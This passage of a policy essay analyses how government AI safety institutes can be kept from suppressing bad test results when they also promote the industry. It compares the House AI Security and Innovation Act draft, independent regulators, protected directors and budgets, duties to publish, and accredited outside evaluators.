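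The argument fails when most of the victims would be people who never bought the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a bad result would prevent a disaster but cost a country's AI companies $1 billion in sales. Hiding it would leave a 2 percent chance of a disaster that costs the companies $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The expected loss from hiding the result is then $0.4 billion for the companies and $4.4 billion for everyone, including the companies. A ministry that cares only about the industry will therefore hide the result, while one that cares about the public will publish it.

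If the chance of disaster were 10 percent, the companies' expected losses alone would be $2 billion, and both ministries would publish. The goals of safety and promotion therefore align on dangers likely to hurt the industry soon. They conflict over rare disasters that mostly hurt outsiders, such as an attack with a biological weapon, which are the dangers governments created AI institutes to study. A minister who expects to leave office before any disaster has even less reason to publish.

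### The House bill and the case for one body

A combined body may have political advantages, because politicians who would vote against a safety regulator may support a body that also promises to help American companies. When the Commerce Department changed the center's mission in 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a sign of understanding that innovation and security "must go hand in hand", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

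A bill to put the center into law supports this view. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

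The House Science Committee's June 16 draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would change less than its supporters might hope.

| Feature | The center now | Under the June 16 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can abolish it | The Commerce Department | Congress, though the law would lapse after five years |
| Mission | Testing, opposing foreign rules and seeking dominance in standards | Measuring risks, sharing information about them and ensuring US leadership |
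| American models | Tests under voluntary agreements | A duty to evaluate them, still under voluntary agreements |
| Director | NIST's director, temporarily | An appointee of the Commerce Secretary, with no fixed term |
| Contact with the White House | Informal reporting | A place in any White House process on AI policy, and a right to advise the National Security Council directly |
| Publishing evaluations | No legal duty | The director's choice |
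| Power over companies | None | None |
| Yearly funding | $10 million | Up to $20 million |

The draft would write a dual mandate into law, because it lists US leadership beside measuring risks without ranking them. It improves on the center's present duties by omitting the duty to oppose foreign regulation. But it lets the director take any other action needed to ensure US leadership, so a director could resume that work.

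The place in White House discussions would give the director a regular chance to be heard, like the one BSEE's head had at the Interior Department, without having to rely on a friendly chief of staff. The duty to evaluate American models is also useful, because the center's recent published assessments have focused on Chinese ones.

Another clause protects developers that share information. The center could not make the information public without their consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the related activity. This might encourage companies to be frank, which matters because offshore companies hesitated to tell BSEE about near misses. But a state regulator that learned of a danger this way could not act on that information.

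Broad support for the bill did not produce much money. Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Babin, even suggested that funding should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. Transformer reports that a House rule kept the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would only authorize the $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

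The committee's vote on June 25 is the latest action listed in the American Institute of Physics' record of the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then take over the majority, as Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. A change of majority might lead to a stronger safety bill, but the center could also lose the bipartisan support that its mixed mission helped to win.

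### Stronger protection inside one body

A government can keep promotion and safety oversight in one body but give the safety staff their own head and budget. The head would choose what to test, and moving the money to promotional work would require a visible decision. A minister can usually arrange this without a new law. The European Commission, for example, could give the AI Office's safety and compliance staff a separate director.

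But later leaders can undo the arrangement just as easily. BSEE's leaders did this with its environmental staff. A separate head also has little protection from a minister who wants to hide a result.

The Federation of American Scientists tried to solve that problem with its plan for a larger US center, called "CAISI+". The center would stay in the Commerce Department, but a law would make its director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. A Commerce Secretary worried about sales could not easily keep such a warning from the president.

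The plan would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing site secure enough to hold a developer's model. Testers could then study the model's weights without relying on the developer's computers. GAO would review the center after three years, and the National Academies would judge the quality of its science.

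Most of the plan's benefit would come from this extra capacity. A small AI institute that lacks expertise could make the kind of mistakes MMS made at Macondo. But a warning sent straight to the president achieves little if the president also wants to keep it quiet. Companies could still refuse to take part, although the plan suggests studying whether the center needs a legal right to see models or demand evidence.

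### A different department or an independent regulator

Moving an institute to another department stops the minister for industry from overruling it. According to Transformer, some US lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. Each has its own interest in AI. The Energy Department has experts on national security but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department uses AI, so it might welcome a dangerous ability that a safety agency would want to remove. The State Department may have to defend American companies against foreign rules.

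The Energy Department looks like the best fit of the three, but the center would lose daily contact with NIST's standards experts, and the president would still control both departments. Promotion can also move with an institute, as it did when Britain moved its AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. The House draft would leave the center in Commerce, though it would let the Commerce Secretary study moving it elsewhere within the department.

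An independent regulator created by law would be better protected from promotion, and the law could let it demand access to a model, test it and block its release. The British Parliament's human rights committee wants roughly this. Creating and staffing such a regulator would be difficult, because lawmakers would have to agree on its powers and it would have to compete with companies and existing institutes for the same few experts.

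American law has made this design less effective. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that two Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. The June 2026 ruling lets presidents dismiss commissioners at will. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so an AI regulator could lose more often when companies challenge its rules.

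Congress does not seem to be heading toward an independent regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. All three would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released.

Such powers would fix the testing center's main weakness, but they would also make the US arrangement much more like MMS. A regulator that approves models can be pressed to rush its approvals, and the Commerce Secretary would be responsible for both blocking a model and helping the company that made it. The case for separation therefore grows stronger as the regulator gains power.

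State attorneys general offer another kind of separation because they do not answer to the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills, they could choose to receive developers' reports of serious incidents, which would make it harder for a federal official to suppress a report by ignoring it. They could also seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), a summary of the July version by Representative Trahan's office.

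Congress could also remove this check. Senate negotiators wanted federal power to block unsafe models but also planned to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). One national rule would be simpler for companies, but it would leave most enforcement to officials who answer to one president.

### Protecting the director and the budget

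A fixed term makes it harder to remove a director over an unwelcome finding. If Collin Burns had held a five-year term and could have been dismissed only for misconduct, the administration could not have replaced him so easily within days. The same protection would also make it hard to remove a bad director.

The Supreme Court's June ruling makes such protection from dismissal doubtful for the head of a US regulator. The ruling's effect on lower-ranking officials appointed by a Secretary is less clear. Congress could instead require the president to give advance notice and reasons for a dismissal, as it does for inspectors general. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without the required notice. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not give the inspectors general their jobs back.

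The House draft contains neither a fixed term nor a notice requirement. It would require the Secretary to appoint the center's first director within three months, but it sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves.

A director also needs money that politicians cannot easily withhold. A levy of 0.5 percent on the revenue of four companies with $5 billion each would raise the $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for the center. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for very large developers at $5 billion in revenue, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes bills.

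If a levy were based on revenue, the regulator's income would grow with the industry's sales, creating a smaller version of the conflict that royalties created at MMS. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the total each year and dividing it among the companies, though they could still cut the total if they disliked the regulator's findings.

Companies could also pay for outside testing through a shared fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor. Assessors would then not depend on fees from the companies they assess. But if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the assessments can stop paying.

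### A legal duty to publish

Even a well-funded director with a secure job might decide not to publish a bad result. A law could require an institute to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, and to send any secret details to a legislative committee. An official who wanted to hide a finding would then have to break the law or give the committee a reason for withholding it.

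A duty to publish would have made the 2026 pause in the US center's reports harder to order informally. But developers might refuse voluntary tests if they knew the public would hear about failures, so the duty works best alongside a legal right of access. Testers would also have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

Under the House draft, the director "may" publish evaluations. That gives the decision to the director instead of the White House, but a director whom the Secretary can dismiss may not dare to publish. The clause about developers' consent covers information that a company gives the center, which arguably doesn't include findings by the center's own testers. A company could still object to publication on the grounds that a finding reveals what it shared, such as how its safeguards work.

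In June, Senator Budd's office made a promotional argument for publication, writing that open research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem". This argument may persuade officials who would not listen to one about safety. It is weaker for a report that might drive customers away from an American product, so it cannot replace a legal duty to publish.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish reports on their own models' abilities and risks. Developers could remove material to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These reasons are legitimate, but together they could allow a developer to remove most of the important details of a bad result unless someone outside the company checks the deletions.

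A duty to publish cannot stop officials from choosing an easy test or softening the conclusions. Testers could reduce this risk by recording the method and what would count as failure before they begin, as medical researchers do when they register a clinical trial.

### Accredited outside evaluators

Governments can also license private organizations to do the testing. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the usual version, which Fathom supports. The government sets safety standards, licensed organizations check whether models meet them, and developers that opt in gain public trust and more legal certainty. An official could not easily hide a danger that people outside the government had found.

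The idea has support in both US parties. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a role for "independent judges". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would have NIST set standards and have the government and outside groups test continuously. An aide told Roll Call that weapons tests might need national security experts, while outsiders might be suited to test whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

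Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the riskiest models are already expected to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This partly makes up for the AI Office's dual role in promoting and overseeing AI, because outside evaluators can examine the same models.

A company may choose and pay its own evaluator, which gives an evaluator that wants to keep the customer a reason to be lenient, even if no official has asked it to be. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an evaluator to each audit. The evaluator would then have less to gain from pleasing the developer.

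The clearinghouse would need enough qualified evaluators, and each one would need secure access to a company's most valuable secrets. As a government body, it would also need protection itself. If the Commerce Department ran it, an official could refuse to accredit a strict evaluator or give the hardest cases to a lenient one.

An evaluator's findings may also have no consequences. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have reported its audits to the testing center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Transformer notes that developers would not have had to follow the verifier's recommendations. It adds that a clause overriding state laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

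### One bad result under three designs

Suppose that four weeks before a leading American company is due to release a model, testers find that the model gives untrained people substantial help with making a biological weapon. The company expects the model to bring in billions of dollars. That week, the Commerce Secretary is trying to persuade a foreign government to drop a testing rule.

The table shows who could delay or bury the finding under three designs: the House draft, a regulator outside Commerce with legal access and a duty to publish, and the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse. It assumes the clearinghouse is voluntary and cannot block models.

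| Step | Center under the House draft | Separate regulator | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The company can refuse | The company can only delay, for example by going to court | The company can stay out |
| Confirming the finding | The director, the NIST director or the Commerce Secretary can ask for more tests | The regulator's head can ask for more tests | The evaluator or the clearinghouse can ask for more tests |
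| Warning the White House | The director can stay silent | The regulator's head can stay silent | The clearinghouse can stay silent |
| Stopping the release | Only the company can decide to wait | The regulator can block it, but the president can replace its head | Only the company can decide to wait |
| Telling the public | The director can choose not to, and the company can withhold consent for its information | The government can classify details, but has to tell the legislature | A contract can keep the evaluator quiet |

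Under the House draft, the test result could be suppressed without anyone giving an improper order. The Secretary can ask for another round of tests, the company can release the model on schedule, and the director can decide not to publish. Each decision might look reasonable by itself. The director's right to go to the National Security Council is the best protection, but a director who uses it could lose their job.

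Suppressing the result at the separate regulator takes a more visible act. The president would have to dismiss the regulator's head, or an official would have to classify the finding and explain that decision to the legislature. The regulator could still make a bad decision without pressure, for example because it lacked an expert who understood the test.

The clearinghouse makes the finding harder to forget, because a private evaluator has a copy. That helps only if the evaluator is allowed to report directly to someone with power over the model. Otherwise the clearinghouse's managers could withhold the result while the company released the model.

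These safeguards can work together. The evaluator could send its finding to the company, the regulator and a committee of the legislature on the same day, and the regulator could delay the release until it had answered the finding in writing. An official who wanted to hide the danger would then have to stop the evaluator from testing for it. The law could make that harder by requiring a test for biological weapons risk before every major release, and by letting the evaluator update the method as models change.
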